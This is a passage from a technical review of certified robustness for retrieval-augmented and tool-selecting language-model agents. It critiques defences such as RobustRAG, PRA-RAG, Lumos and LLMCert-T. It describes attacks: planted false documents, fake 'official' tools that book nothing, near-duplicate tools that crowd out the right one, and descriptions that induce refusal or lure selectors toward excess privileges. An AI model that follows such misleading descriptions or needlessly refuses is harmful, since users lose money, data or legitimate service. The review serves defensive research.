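With one supporting document, the condition is p > 1, which no deletion rate can satisfy. With two, it is p + p² > 1, so p must exceed about 0.618. Even at the best deletion rate, about 0.82, only 27% of the copies are sure to vote for the right answer, while 18% may vote for the wrong one and 54% abstain. Requiring more than half of all copies, including those that abstain, to vote for the right answer would raise the minimum from two supporting documents to four.

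With r inserted distractors, the condition becomes p^r(1 − p^s) > 1 − p^r. Some deletion rate satisfies it exactly when s > r. At a very high deletion rate, almost every non-empty copy contains just one document, so smoothing becomes a vote of s documents against r distractors.

Xiang and colleagues state the same limit as a general rule, that robust answers are possible only when useful documents outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person could not tell which side to believe without another source of information. A system can avoid this limit only by using something besides the documents' contents, such as a trusted source.

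Deletion has one advantage over voting on single documents, because some copies contain several documents that the model can combine. But certifying answers that combine documents takes a lot of redundancy. If an answer needs one document of each of two kinds, a certificate against one distractor requires at least three documents of each kind and a deletion rate of roughly 0.7 to 0.75.

The rule also shows that the certificate depends heavily on the assumed value of k′. An attacker may find it hard to get several pages into the top ten results of a major search engine, but can easily send six emails to an inbox that an agent reads and outvote five honest messages. Because the certificate counts documents, not authors, someone has to establish separately how many documents one attacker can supply.

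### PRA-RAG certifies a distance

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, certify something other than the answer. Their method represents each document by an embedding and combines the documents as follows:

1. Form every subset of three documents from the eight retrieved.
2. Represent each subset by joining its documents' embeddings into one long vector.
3. Find the subset whose vector is the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the subset vectors.
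4. Average the embeddings of the three documents in that subset, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and pass the result to the model.

The certificate bounds the angle by which an attacker can move the chosen vector. If one ball contains a majority of the subsets before the attack, another contains a majority after it, and enough subsets are unchanged, then the two balls must overlap, so their centres cannot be too far apart.

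This limit does not directly show whether the answer is right. Changing £200 to £700 might barely move an embedding, but it would change the booking. The limits are also loose. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, under an attack that planted false facts, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero. For Vicuna-7B, the largest average limit was about 134 degrees.

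The method also requires more than half of the subsets to be free of malicious documents. One bad document among eight appears in 21 of the 56 subsets, which leaves 35 clean ones. Two bad documents leave only 20, which is too few. By comparison, a vote among eight useful documents could withstand the replacement of three, since the other five would still win.

| Retrieved documents | Subset size | Malicious documents | Clean subsets | Clean majority? |
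|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 35 of 56 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 20 of 56 | No |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 84 of 220 | No |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 560 of 1,140 | No |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 4,368 of 15,504 | No |

The paper reports bounds for the settings in the last three rows, although those settings do not meet its condition. It also treats larger subsets as more robust because the reported bounds shrink, but larger subsets are more likely to include a malicious document.

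A clean majority does not guarantee a clean choice either, because a ball of mostly clean subsets may have a contaminated one at its centre. The main text says the method does not assume "strict geometric separability" between clean and poisoned documents. But an appendix assumes a gap between the clean majority and every contaminated subset, and calls this condition necessary for choosing clean documents. An attacker may leave no gap by writing a document that closely resembles the honest ones apart from the price.

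When there are more than 200 subsets, Tan and colleagues use a random sample. They prove that the sampled radius is unlikely to be larger than the true one, but a certificate requires assurance that it is unlikely to be smaller, because a radius that is too small understates how far the attacker can move the result.

PRA-RAG's guarantee is untested and so offers little assurance, but the method worked well as a filter in experiments. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the attack that planted false facts succeeded 1% of the time against PRA-RAG, compared with 46% for ordinary RAG and 9% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was 62%, slightly below RobustRAG's 66%.

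### Removing documents that disagree

RobustRAG's keyword method discards much of what the documents contain. Shen and colleagues instead use the answers generated from each document separately to decide which documents to trust, then let the model read the trusted documents together. A classifier checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets tie for largest, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents.

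If the classifier is perfect, the honest documents all agree, and malicious documents are in the minority, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of honest documents. The main theorem allows for classifier errors. If those errors are independent and at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the chance of keeping a malicious document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows.

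The theorem gives little assurance for realistic numbers of documents. With ten documents, the proof allows a failure probability above 50%. The permitted error rate between honest answers also falls as the number of documents rises, from about 6% with eight honest documents to 0.6% with 80. Simulations were more encouraging, with almost no failures for up to about three malicious documents out of ten, but they also drew the errors independently, whereas a real attacker could look for wording that the classifier misses every time.

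Some harmful answers may not contradict anything. If honest pages recommend one booking tool and a malicious page recommends both that tool and an overpriced rival, a good classifier might correctly find no contradiction.

In tests with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the method had a clean accuracy of 70%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. Its accuracy was 68% with one malicious document in first place and 60% with one in tenth place. It also produced better biographies than RobustRAG, which suggests that reading whole documents helps with longer answers.

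For longer lists, Shen and colleagues repeatedly draw two documents at random, favouring those ranked higher, and apply the same filter to the resulting answers. If malicious documents have 10% of the total weight, each pair has an 81% chance of being clean, and Shen and colleagues prove that at least half of 20 pairs will be clean with a probability of at least 97.8%. In their experiments, the first result alone has 10% of the weight. An attacker who controlled the first four would have about 35%, and most pairs would then include a malicious document. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, let the attacker place documents at any rank in the list.

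*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters documents by how they shift the internal state of a separate neural network. This network reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system removes documents whose shifts are far from the majority. The theorem guarantees that no malicious documents remain, but not that the answer is correct. It assumes that most documents are honest, that honest documents cause similar shifts, and that malicious documents cause clearly different shifts from honest ones.

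These conditions are stricter than they appear. The method subtracts the average shift from every document's shift, so the adjusted shifts add up to zero. With nine honest documents and one malicious one, the average honest shift is then a ninth as long as the malicious one. The theorem applies only if no two honest shifts differ by more than about 9% of the malicious shift's length. Search results that include old price lists and a caterer's menu are unlikely to produce shifts that similar.

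In Quan and colleagues' tests with one malicious document out of ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time. The filter also sometimes removed useful material. With Llama-3.1-8B on the MS-MARCO dataset, accuracy without an attack fell from 86% to 72%.

Other defences look for suspiciously similar documents. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and removes groups that appear coordinated, relying on experiments instead of a certificate. *GuardRAG* notes that signs of coordination may be too weak to detect when there are only a few malicious documents, which is where voting works best. The filter may also remove honest documents because they agree closely, and a vote needs that agreement to build a margin.

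## Bounds over a declared distribution of distractors

Smoothing and voting usually protect an answer against only a few inserted tokens or a minority of misleading documents. A statistical certificate can cover whole web pages and tools, but it bounds the agent's average success over a declared distribution of distractors, not its success against every distractor. It doesn't require a measure of distance between texts or access to the model's weights.

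For the room-booking assistant, an evaluator might proceed as follows:

1. Draw a date, a number of people and a budget, and write a request from them.
2. Draw three pages from a stored collection of 10,000 and one rival tool from a catalogue of 500.
3. Put the pages and tools in random order and run the agent.
4. Count a success if the agent books the right room through the right tool.
5. Repeat with fresh draws and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count.

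This process can produce about 80 trillion combinations of distractors for a single request, but that number does not affect the bound. With 250 trials, a 95% interval is never wider than about 13 percentage points.

Unlike smoothing, a statistical certificate adds no computation when the agent runs, because the evaluator runs the trials only once. But it does not make the agent more robust, and it does not cover any particular decision. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* similarly notes that average accuracy gives no guarantee for a particular input, and proposes training models to prove each answer correct to a checking program. That would help only with tasks for which someone can write such a program.

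### Certificates for reading comprehension

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh used this method in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024) to test how well models answer questions from supplied text. They published a later version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. The figures below come from the April 2025 preprint.

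The questions come from knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities, such as people or drugs, joined by labelled relations. Wikidata5m covers about five million Wikipedia subjects. PrimeKG covers about 17,000 diseases, along with related drugs, genes and symptoms. A trial with Wikidata5m works as follows:

1. Start from a fixed entity, such as the television character Chandler Bing, and follow random links to form a path of two to five entities.
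2. Turn the path into a question that gives only the starting point and the relations, such as "Chandler Bing → (actor) → (birth date) → ?". The program picks at random among synonyms for each name and relation.
3. Collect text about every entity on the path, so that the prompt contains the evidence for the answer.
4. Add text about a distractor and shuffle the text.
5. List several possible answers, including the distractor, and ask the model for the number of the right one.
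6. Check that number with a text-matching rule.

The distractor is an entity that fits one of the middle steps but does not lead to the answer. Suppose the graph listed a second actor, who played Chandler Bing as a child, but had no birth date for that actor. Text about the second actor could lead the model away from the correct path. The program does not use alternatives at the last step, because those would be correct answers.

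A one-step question therefore cannot have a distractor of this kind. The preprint describes path lengths as uniform between two and five entities, so about a quarter of the trials in the distractor setting would be one-step questions with no such distractor. The bounds for that setting would probably be lower without these trials.

Chaudhary and colleagues set up 50 distributions from Wikidata5m, one for each starting entity, and nine from PrimeKG, each with a fixed question pattern. They ran 250 trials for each distribution and computed 95% intervals. The table shows the average lower and upper bounds. All the models date from 2024 and are now obsolete.

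| Model | General knowledge, no distractors | General knowledge, distractors | Medicine, no distractors | Medicine, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72–83% | 43–56% | 96–99% | 89–96% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
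| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

Every model did worse with distractors, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost 30 points on general knowledge. Accuracy without distractors poorly predicted which model would do best with them. On the medical questions, Phi-3 scored slightly higher than the larger Llama model without distractors but about eight points lower with them.

The preprint claims that each model's upper bound with distractors is consistently below its lower bound without them, but this is not true for Gemini 1.5 Pro on medicine, where the upper bound with distractors is 98% and the lower bound without them is 97%. The drop in its success rate is still very unlikely to be due to chance, because the nine medical distributions total 2,250 trials per setting, enough to estimate a model's average success rate to within about two percentage points.

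It is harder to say how much of the drop comes from the distracting text, because the distractor setting also shuffles the text and offers the distractor as a possible answer. In the other setting, the program removes sentences that describe competing relations of the same type, which makes that setting unusually clean.

### Writing a distribution as a program

Earlier certificates of this kind each needed custom code. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying the distributions. A Lumos program first sets the confidence level, the number of trials and the method for computing the bound. The main part describes a single trial, and the last line passes the judge's verdict to the bound calculation. Lumos then runs the trial the set number of times, each time from the same state but with fresh random numbers.

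One example recreates the medical questions from PrimeKG. The program draws a drug, a disease that the drug treats and another disease that makes the drug unsafe. If it draws metoprolol, hypertension and asthma, the model must name the drug that treats hypertension but is unsafe for people with asthma. The program adds three other drugs as distractors. Another blood-pressure drug that is safe for people with asthma would be a strong distractor, because it meets one of the two conditions.

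Every random draw in Lumos uses a weighting function that the evaluator can change without rewriting the rest of the program. An evaluator who finds the distractors too easy could give ten times the weight to drugs for the same disease and rerun the program.

Chaudhary and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write Lumos programs from plain-English descriptions. After they revised the descriptions up to three times, the model produced correct programs for all six specifications they tried. The programs were about half as long as equivalent Python programs, so a reviewer can more easily check what the certificate covers.

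### What upper and lower bounds imply

Let s(d) be the probability that the agent succeeds when it faces distractor d. Its success rate under a distribution D is the average of s(d) over draws from D. An average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so

worst-case success ≤ average success under D ≤ upper bound

This holds for any distribution made up of distractors that an attacker could use. If an evaluator certifies that the agent succeeds at most 30% of the time under D, an attacker can keep the agent's success rate at or below 30% by drawing distractors at random from D, without having to find the worst one.

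A lower bound gives no such information about the worst case:

lower bound ≤ average success under D

The worst-case success rate could be anywhere from zero up to the average.

Suppose 95% of draws from D are harmless and the other 5% always make the agent fail. An evaluator runs 1,000 trials and sees 950 successes, which gives a 95% confidence lower bound of about 0.94 on the success rate. That bound is useful to someone whose distractors come from D, but an attacker who sends only harmful distractors can make the agent fail every time. The upper bound from the same trials, about 0.96, is also a valid upper limit on the worst-case success rate, but it is too high to be informative.

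More trials would not solve this problem. With a million trials, both bounds would be very close to 0.95, but the worst-case success rate would still be zero.

A harsher distribution gives a more informative upper bound on the worst-case success rate. If the evaluator draws only from the harmful 5%, 20 trials without a success show, with 95% confidence, that this rate is at most 14%. The evaluator can search for damaging distractors without limit before choosing the distribution, provided they use fresh trials for the bound.

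Statistical certificates therefore work well for proving that an agent is weak. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) used them to bound the risk of catastrophic responses over a distribution of conversations, and found a lower bound of up to 70% for the worst model. That model stayed safe in at most 30% of conversations from that distribution, so its worst-case safety rate is also at most 30%.

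A lower bound supports deployment only if the agent will face distractors like the declared ones.

### When real distractors differ

The main objection to statistical certificates is that real distractors may follow a different distribution from the declared one. For the medical results above, Chaudhary and colleagues generated sentences from templates that state one relation at a time, because PrimeKG contains no descriptive text. A model with a lower bound of 92% on these sentences may not do as well on clinical notes, which are much less orderly.

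Changing the input can greatly affect a model's success rate even when the task stays the same. In one Lumos test, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL had to say whether a right turn was possible in simulated street scenes. Its success rate was between 78% and 88% in clear weather but between 3% and 10% in heavy rain, although the road was clear for the turn in both cases.

A certificate can still carry over to a different distribution if the difference has a known limit. If no distractor is more than c times as common in practice as in the declared distribution, then

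real failure rate ≤ c × declared failure rate

With a declared failure rate of at most 1% and c = 3, the real failure rate is at most 3%. A developer might be able to justify a choice of c for ordinary web pages by comparing the sample with the agent's logs. That comparison doesn't work against an attacker. In the example above, an attacker who sends only the harmful 5% makes those distractors 20 times as common, which raises the bound to 20 × 5% = 100%. If a distractor never appears in the declared distribution, no finite c is large enough.

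Defenders of the method reply that anyone can inspect an explicit distribution, replace it and rerun the trials. The right-turn test shows why inspection matters. Its specification makes "yes" the correct answer in every trial, so a model that becomes more cautious in the rain will fail most of them. In a braking test, where only some scenes contained a barrier, heavy rain raised Qwen2-VL's success rate from 49–61% to 79–90%. A reader who saw only the right-turn result might wrongly conclude that the model could not interpret any rainy scene.

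Each of the reading-comprehension certificates took only 10 to 20 minutes to produce, so an evaluator could certify several kinds of distractor separately and then combine the results. In *No More, No Less*, MiniMax-M2.7's resistance ranged from 50% to 88% depending on the kind of distractor, so an equal mixture of the easiest and hardest kinds would give 69%, ignoring sampling error. If the mixture changed, a company could update its estimate without running new trials.

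New trials help less if the replacement distribution is too similar to the original. Chaudhary and colleagues chose reading-comprehension distractors mostly from near the start of the path, mostly from near the answer, or evenly along it. Gemini 1.5 Flash had average bounds of 42% and 55% in all three cases. But the distractors all came from the same graph and met the same definition, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of distractor.

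A distribution can include an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. In one of the conversation tests that Chaudhary and colleagues recreated in Lumos, the program moves to a question less similar to the harmful goal if the model refuses, and to a more similar one if the model complies. The certificate covers only this rule for choosing questions, and a real attacker can use a different one.

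### Conditions for a valid bound

The trials must be independent, so Lumos requires that tools and judges keep no memory between them. A language model acting as judge must start a new session for each trial. An agent with long-term memory must also be reset, because a distractor from one trial could otherwise affect the next.

The questions must also be drawn from the distribution that the claim describes. If all 250 questions start from Chandler Bing, the certificate covers only those kinds of questions. Chaudhary and colleagues chose their 50 starting entities for having many links or dense surroundings, so even the combined results do not support a claim about a random Wikipedia subject. To support that claim, the program would have to draw a new starting entity at random in every trial.

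Producing many certificates makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. With 50 certificates at 95% confidence, an average of up to 2.5 could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 50 are right, an evaluator can raise the confidence level of each to 99.9%, which widens the largest interval for 250 trials from about 13 points to about 21. The same problem arises if an evaluator tests several distributions and publishes only the best lower bound.

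The model must also stay fixed, since even compressing it can move the bounds in either direction. When Chaudhary and colleagues compressed the models to four bits per weight, the larger Llama model's bounds on medical questions with distractors fell from 84–92% to 79–88%. For a three-billion-parameter version of Phi-3, they rose from 70–81% to 74–83%.

The bounds also depend on how the model picks its words. In a Lumos test of whether Qwen-3 (4B) would reveal an email address, the bounds on the probability that it kept the address private were 94–99% with the default settings. When the calculation covered all the texts the model could generate, weighted by their probability, the average bounds were 52–76%. A certificate for the default settings may therefore not hold for a user who makes the model's output more random.

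Finally, the judge must be sound. If it accepts a fraction *a* of the wrong outputs, the true failure rate can be up to 1/(1 − *a*) times the measured one. For example, if it accepts half of them, a measured success rate of 95% could mean a true rate of 90%.

A judge that rejects correct outputs can make an upper bound too low. The reading-comprehension rule checks for a particular reply format, so it may reject a correct answer in a different format. It can also mark a correct choice as wrong if the PrimeKG graph lacks a link between a drug and a disease that the drug treats.

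The rule also counts lucky guesses as successes. The worked examples in the prompt have five possible answers. If the test questions do too, random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the smallest Llama model's 22–33% on general knowledge with distractors is not much better.

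## Choosing a tool from a pool that contains misleading ones

An agent may have access to hundreds of tools, too many to describe in one prompt. A retriever therefore compares the user's request with every tool's description and passes the closest matches, called the slate, to a model called the selector, which picks one. Neither the retriever nor the selector has access to a tool's code, so both rely on the publisher's description. A tool with a misleading description can push the right tool off the slate, or look like the better choice when both are on it.

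Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) introduced ToolCert, a statistical certificate that covers both steps, in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*. In 2026 they revised the paper as *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, renamed the method LLMCert-T and changed the kind of bound it reports. The figures here are for LLMCert-T, except in the comparison of the two versions.

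### How a trial works

Each trial tests one request over up to ten rounds:

1. Draw a request from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use.
2. Have a second language model, the generator, write five tools, and add them to a pool of 300.
3. Let the retriever choose a slate of ten.
4. Let the selector pick one tool, and let a judge decide whether the choice meets the requirement under test.
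5. If it does, have the generator write five new tools in response to that choice, and repeat from step 3.

A trial ends at the first wrong choice and succeeds only if the selector is right in all ten rounds. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per test and computed a 95% upper bound on the satisfaction probability, which here is the chance that a trial succeeds. Many trials ended early, so the average trial lasted only 4.2 rounds. A full test took about three and a half hours on four data-centre graphics cards.

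The generator receives the request and the tool that the selector last chose. It writes similar tools and adds signs of credibility, such as a higher version number or a claim of official status. One request in the logs was to book a meeting room for the next afternoon, and the right tool was an ordinary calendar function. The selector instead chose the generator's "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which was described as a verified, enterprise-grade booking service but booked nothing.

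### The five requirements

The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the selector and Gemma 3 (4 billion) as the generator. Without added tools, Llama 3.1 chose correctly 77% of the time, and accuracy across the four main selectors ranged from 71% to 77%.

| Requirement | What counts as success | Upper bound after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading tools | The selector picks a tool that does what the user asked, not a plausible one that doesn't | 0.20 |
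| Crowding | A right tool keeps its place on the slate when near-duplicates compete with it | 0.20 |
| Excess privileges | The selector picks a tool that needs no more permissions than the user has | 0.65 |
| Induced refusal | The selector picks a right tool instead of declining to choose | 0.73 |
| Shifted intent | The selector picks a tool for the exact task, not for a related one | 0.75 |

Listing a user's sent emails requires only ordinary access, but in the test of excess privileges, the selector sometimes chose an administrator's tool whose description claimed that compliance rules required the extra access. In the test of induced refusal, a warning about personal data in one tool's description led the selector to choose no tool, although another on the slate was suitable and harmless.

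The appendix to Yeon and colleagues' paper doesn't support the claim in their introduction that all five requirements show a gap between clean accuracy and the upper bound. They measure the gap from a lower bound on clean accuracy, and averaged over 16 selector-generator pairs, it was only about 0.05 for induced refusal and 0.03 for shifted intent. For Llama 3.1, a clean score of 77% on 1,000 trials would give a lower bound of about 0.75, which is no higher than the upper bound for shifted intent.

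The gaps for misleading tools and crowding are far too large to be sampling error, although the average reported for misleading tools seems too high. The appendix gives that average as about 0.61 and the upper bound as near 0.20 for every pair. No selector had a clean accuracy above 0.77, so a bound of 0.20 leaves a gap of at most 0.57.

### What ten rounds measure

For misleading tools, the upper bound was 0.81 with no added tools, 0.50 after one round, 0.30 after five and 0.20 after ten. The clean score is based on a single choice, while success over ten rounds requires ten correct choices in a row. A selector with an independent 77% chance of choosing correctly each time would get through ten rounds only 7% of the time, even without distractors.

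The milder requirements suggest that repetition explains little of the drop. Yeon and colleagues also ran induced refusal and shifted intent for ten rounds, and the bounds stayed at 0.73 and 0.75. With 1,000 trials, the observed success rates would be two or three points below those bounds. A selector that handles a request correctly once therefore usually does so again. Repetition also can't affect the one-round result, which compares single choices, and 0.50 is still far below 0.77.

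More requests fail in the first round than in any other. Among those that survive it, roughly one in ten fails in each later round. These later failures may come mainly from the nine extra attempts rather than from the generator learning. A trial stops at the first wrong choice, so the generator's only feedback is which acceptable tool the selector picked. A test with ten rounds of tools written without regard to the selector's previous choice would separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of repeated attempts.

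A bound of 0.20 means that, for at least 80% of requests, an attacker who can try ten sets of tools will find one that works. It doesn't mean that an agent in use would choose wrongly 80% of the time. In an experiment closer to an attack with tools prepared in advance, Yeon and colleagues built tools over ten rounds against one selector, froze them, and presented them to a different selector. With Llama 3.1 as the target, the upper bounds were between 0.35 and 0.47, compared with 0.50 for a single round of newly written tools. An attacker can therefore gain something by practising on a different model from the victim's.

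The number of added tools matters too. These bounds are for ten rounds with the same selector and generator.

| Requirement | 1 added tool | 5 added tools | 10 added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tools | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Crowding | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Excess privileges | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Induced refusal | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Shifted intent | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Just one misleading tool at a time, in a pool of 300, lowered the bound to 0.39. RobustRAG answers from each document separately, so the answers from nine good documents can outvote the answer from one bad one. A tool selector reads all the candidate tools together, so nothing limits how much one description can affect its choice.

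### Whether the retriever or the selector fails

To find out whether retrieval or selection caused the failures, Yeon and colleagues included the right tool on every slate. The upper bound was still only 0.43. A perfect retriever would therefore help, but the selector would still fail on most requests.

The size of the slate affects the two steps in opposite ways. The next table comes from a second pool of 300 tools, based on OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services.

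| Tools on the slate | Crowding | Misleading tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

A longer slate makes the right tool harder to displace, but it also leaves more room for tools that might mislead the selector. The choice of retriever also affects the bound for misleading tools. On the original pool, this bound was 0.20 with a retriever that compared meanings, 0.10 with one that matched keywords, and 0.17 with a mixture of the two.

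The crowding results are hard to reconcile with the stated number of added tools. Five tools can displace at most five others from a slate of ten, so a right tool that starts in the top five cannot lose its place. Yet in one example from the logs, near-duplicates of a weather tool filled all ten places by the fifth round. That could happen if the tools from earlier rounds stayed in the pool, but the ToolCert paper describes each new set as replacing the last. If the tools did accumulate, the pool would contain 50 added tools by the tenth round, and the bound would apply to a much heavier attack than the stated five tools.

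The room-booking example raises a similar doubt. In its log, the selector chooses the fake tool in nine of ten rounds, although a trial is supposed to end at the first wrong choice. The examples may come from separate runs, or the procedure may differ from its description. Either way, the one-round figure for misleading tools is easier to interpret than the ten-round figures, because tools cannot accumulate in a single round.

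A certificate applies to a fixed pool, but real pools change as publishers add tools. When Yeon and colleagues added 1,000 harmless tools to the OpenAPI pool, the bound for misleading tools moved from 0.19 to 0.17 and the bound for crowding from 0.22 to 0.19, though these small changes could be sampling error. They suggest a check after each update that takes little compute. It runs only the retriever on held-out requests and measures how much the slates have changed and how often the right tool has dropped off. A large change would trigger a full set of trials. Because the check never runs the selector, it could miss a single persuasive tool that takes one of the ten places without displacing the right tool.

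### From lower bounds to upper bounds

The October 2025 version presented its results as guarantees of worst-case performance, and mainly found that the certified lower bound on accuracy fell close to zero. The ICLR 2026 listing, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, calls the method CATS and still reports lower bounds near zero.

A lower bound of zero holds for every agent, including a perfect one, so it cannot show that an agent is weak. The 2026 version reports upper bounds, which can show weakness.

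The table compares the two versions on misleading tools, which ToolCert called adversarial selection.

| Rounds | ToolCert (2025), lower bound | LLMCert-T (2026), upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 (clean accuracy) | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The 2026 figures must be new results, not the opposite ends of the 2025 confidence intervals. In the first row, the clean accuracy from 2025 is higher than the upper bound from 2026, so the test must have changed. In the second row, the two bounds are 32 points apart, while an interval from 1,000 trials would be only about five or six points wide. Combining the two columns therefore doesn't show that accuracy after one round lies between 18% and 50%.

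The pseudocode in the 2025 version also contains an error. It counts failures, then puts that count into the formula where the number of successes belongs, so the result would be a lower bound on the failure rate. Subtracting that bound from one would give an upper bound on the success rate, which the revision reports. The published figures near zero can't have come from the formula as printed, because an agent that almost always failed would have received a value near one.

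Some of the headline claims were also too strong. The 2025 abstract says attacks on the retrieval and selection stages cut certified accuracy to below 20% after one round, but in the paper's results the lower bound is 18% for misleading tools and 43% for crowding. In the 2026 version, the one-round upper bounds are 50% and 55%, so a single round does serious harm but doesn't cause the collapse the abstract describes.

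### Errors by the judge

The judge in these tests was a language model. To check its verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 200 trial outcomes by hand without seeing them, and a third settled their disagreements. Its verdicts matched the final labels on 186 trials. It wrongly passed eight trials and wrongly failed six.

Yeon and colleagues estimate how much the first kind of error affects the bounds. The bound of 0.20 for misleading tools corresponds to 180 successes in 1,000 trials. The judge had wrongly passed one of the 40 audited trials for that requirement, so they reclassify 25 successes as failures, and the bound drops to 0.18. Two wrong passes in 40 lower the bound for crowding to 0.15.

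These corrections only make the agent's results look worse. Only marking right choices as wrong could invalidate an upper bound. The audit found one such error in 40 for misleading tools and one in 40 for crowding. At that rate, 25 of the recorded failures would be successes, raising the success count from 180 to 205 and the bound from 0.20 to about 0.23.

An audit of 40 trials is too small to measure a rare error rate precisely. One mistake in 40 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 11%. If the judge had wrongly failed 11% of all trials, the bound would be about 0.32, still less than half the clean accuracy, so judge error is unlikely to explain the result for misleading tools. It matters more for induced refusal and shifted intent, where correcting a few verdicts could remove the small gap.

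### Defences, retries and teams of agents

Yeon and colleagues tested five defences, first against tools that the generator wrote without information about the defence, then against new tools designed to get past it. Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to keep instructions separate from data. The perplexity filter detects improbable text. Without any defence, both bounds are 0.20.

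| Defence | Crowding, generator unaware | Crowding, generator aware | Misleading tools, generator unaware | Misleading tools, generator aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened retriever | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| SecAlign | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| StruQ | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Anomaly monitor | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The hardened retriever and the perplexity filter seemed to work well against crowding until the generator adapted to them. Differences up to about 0.04 could be sampling error, so the only clear improvement against an aware generator is SecAlign's 0.27 for crowding.

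StruQ and SecAlign may help so little because a misleading description doesn't have to contain an instruction. "The official tool for all reservations" is a false statement about the tool, and a model can treat it purely as data and still rely on it when choosing.

A later defence, Tool-Guard, did much better against a different kind of attack. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested it against tool descriptions containing malicious instructions, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Tool-Guard checks whether the agent's behaviour fits the task and whether it looks suspicious, and the text given to both checks excludes the poisoned descriptions. The attack success rate stayed below 10% for every model, and it remained very low when attackers who knew the defence repeatedly rewrote their descriptions.

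The proposed explanation for this result is that a poisoned description has to be explicit enough to influence the agent but subtle enough to pass the checks. This conflict does not arise with a fake booking tool, because calling it to book a room fits the task. The call might therefore pass both checks even if the tool books nothing.

Retries help when the agent can tell that something has gone wrong. In a one-round test with misleading tools, the bound rose from 0.50 without a retry to 0.57 with one, or to 0.63 if the system removed the failed tool first. With two retries and a record of what had happened, it reached 0.70. For crowding, the same steps raised the bound from 0.55 to 0.73. These agents received simulated feedback such as a permission error or an irrelevant result. A tool that books the wrong venue at three times the price would return an ordinary confirmation, so the agent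 would have no reason to try again. Retrying also cannot undo a payment or a password leak.

Adding agents had mixed effects. Yeon and colleagues built teams of four agents with two software frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, and tested them on misleading tools over ten rounds.

| System | Clean accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One selector | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| AutoGen team | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| AutoGen team, structured communication | 0.80 | 0.37 |
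| LangGraph team | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| LangGraph team, structured communication | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Structured communication raised the bound for both frameworks. The best team still failed on at least 63% of requests, and the worst did much worse than a single selector. A second agent doesn't provide an independent check if it has read the same misleading description or relies on another agent that has.

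### Results for stronger models

The four main selectors have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and far more capable models are now available. Yeon and colleagues tested one larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with frozen tools built against the smaller selectors. The upper bounds were between 0.40 and 0.55, which is better than the small models did against tools built for them, but still a high failure rate against tools not tuned to Gemini.

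Anand and Chattaraj (2026) compare Llama 3.1 directly with stronger models in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*. They planted misleading tools among 12 real ones and ran eight models on 120 tasks, three times each. Each planted tool tested for one weakness, for example by requiring an input the agent could not supply or by exaggerating what the tool could do. The table gives the results for six of the models.

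| Model | Runs in which it called a planted tool | Share of those runs in which it then called a right tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 45% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 was the model most easily misled, so LLMCert-T's figures for it are probably a poor guide to how the strongest models would perform. But more capable models were not always harder to mislead. GPT-5.2 called planted tools about ten times as often as Claude Opus 4.8 and more than three times as often as the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

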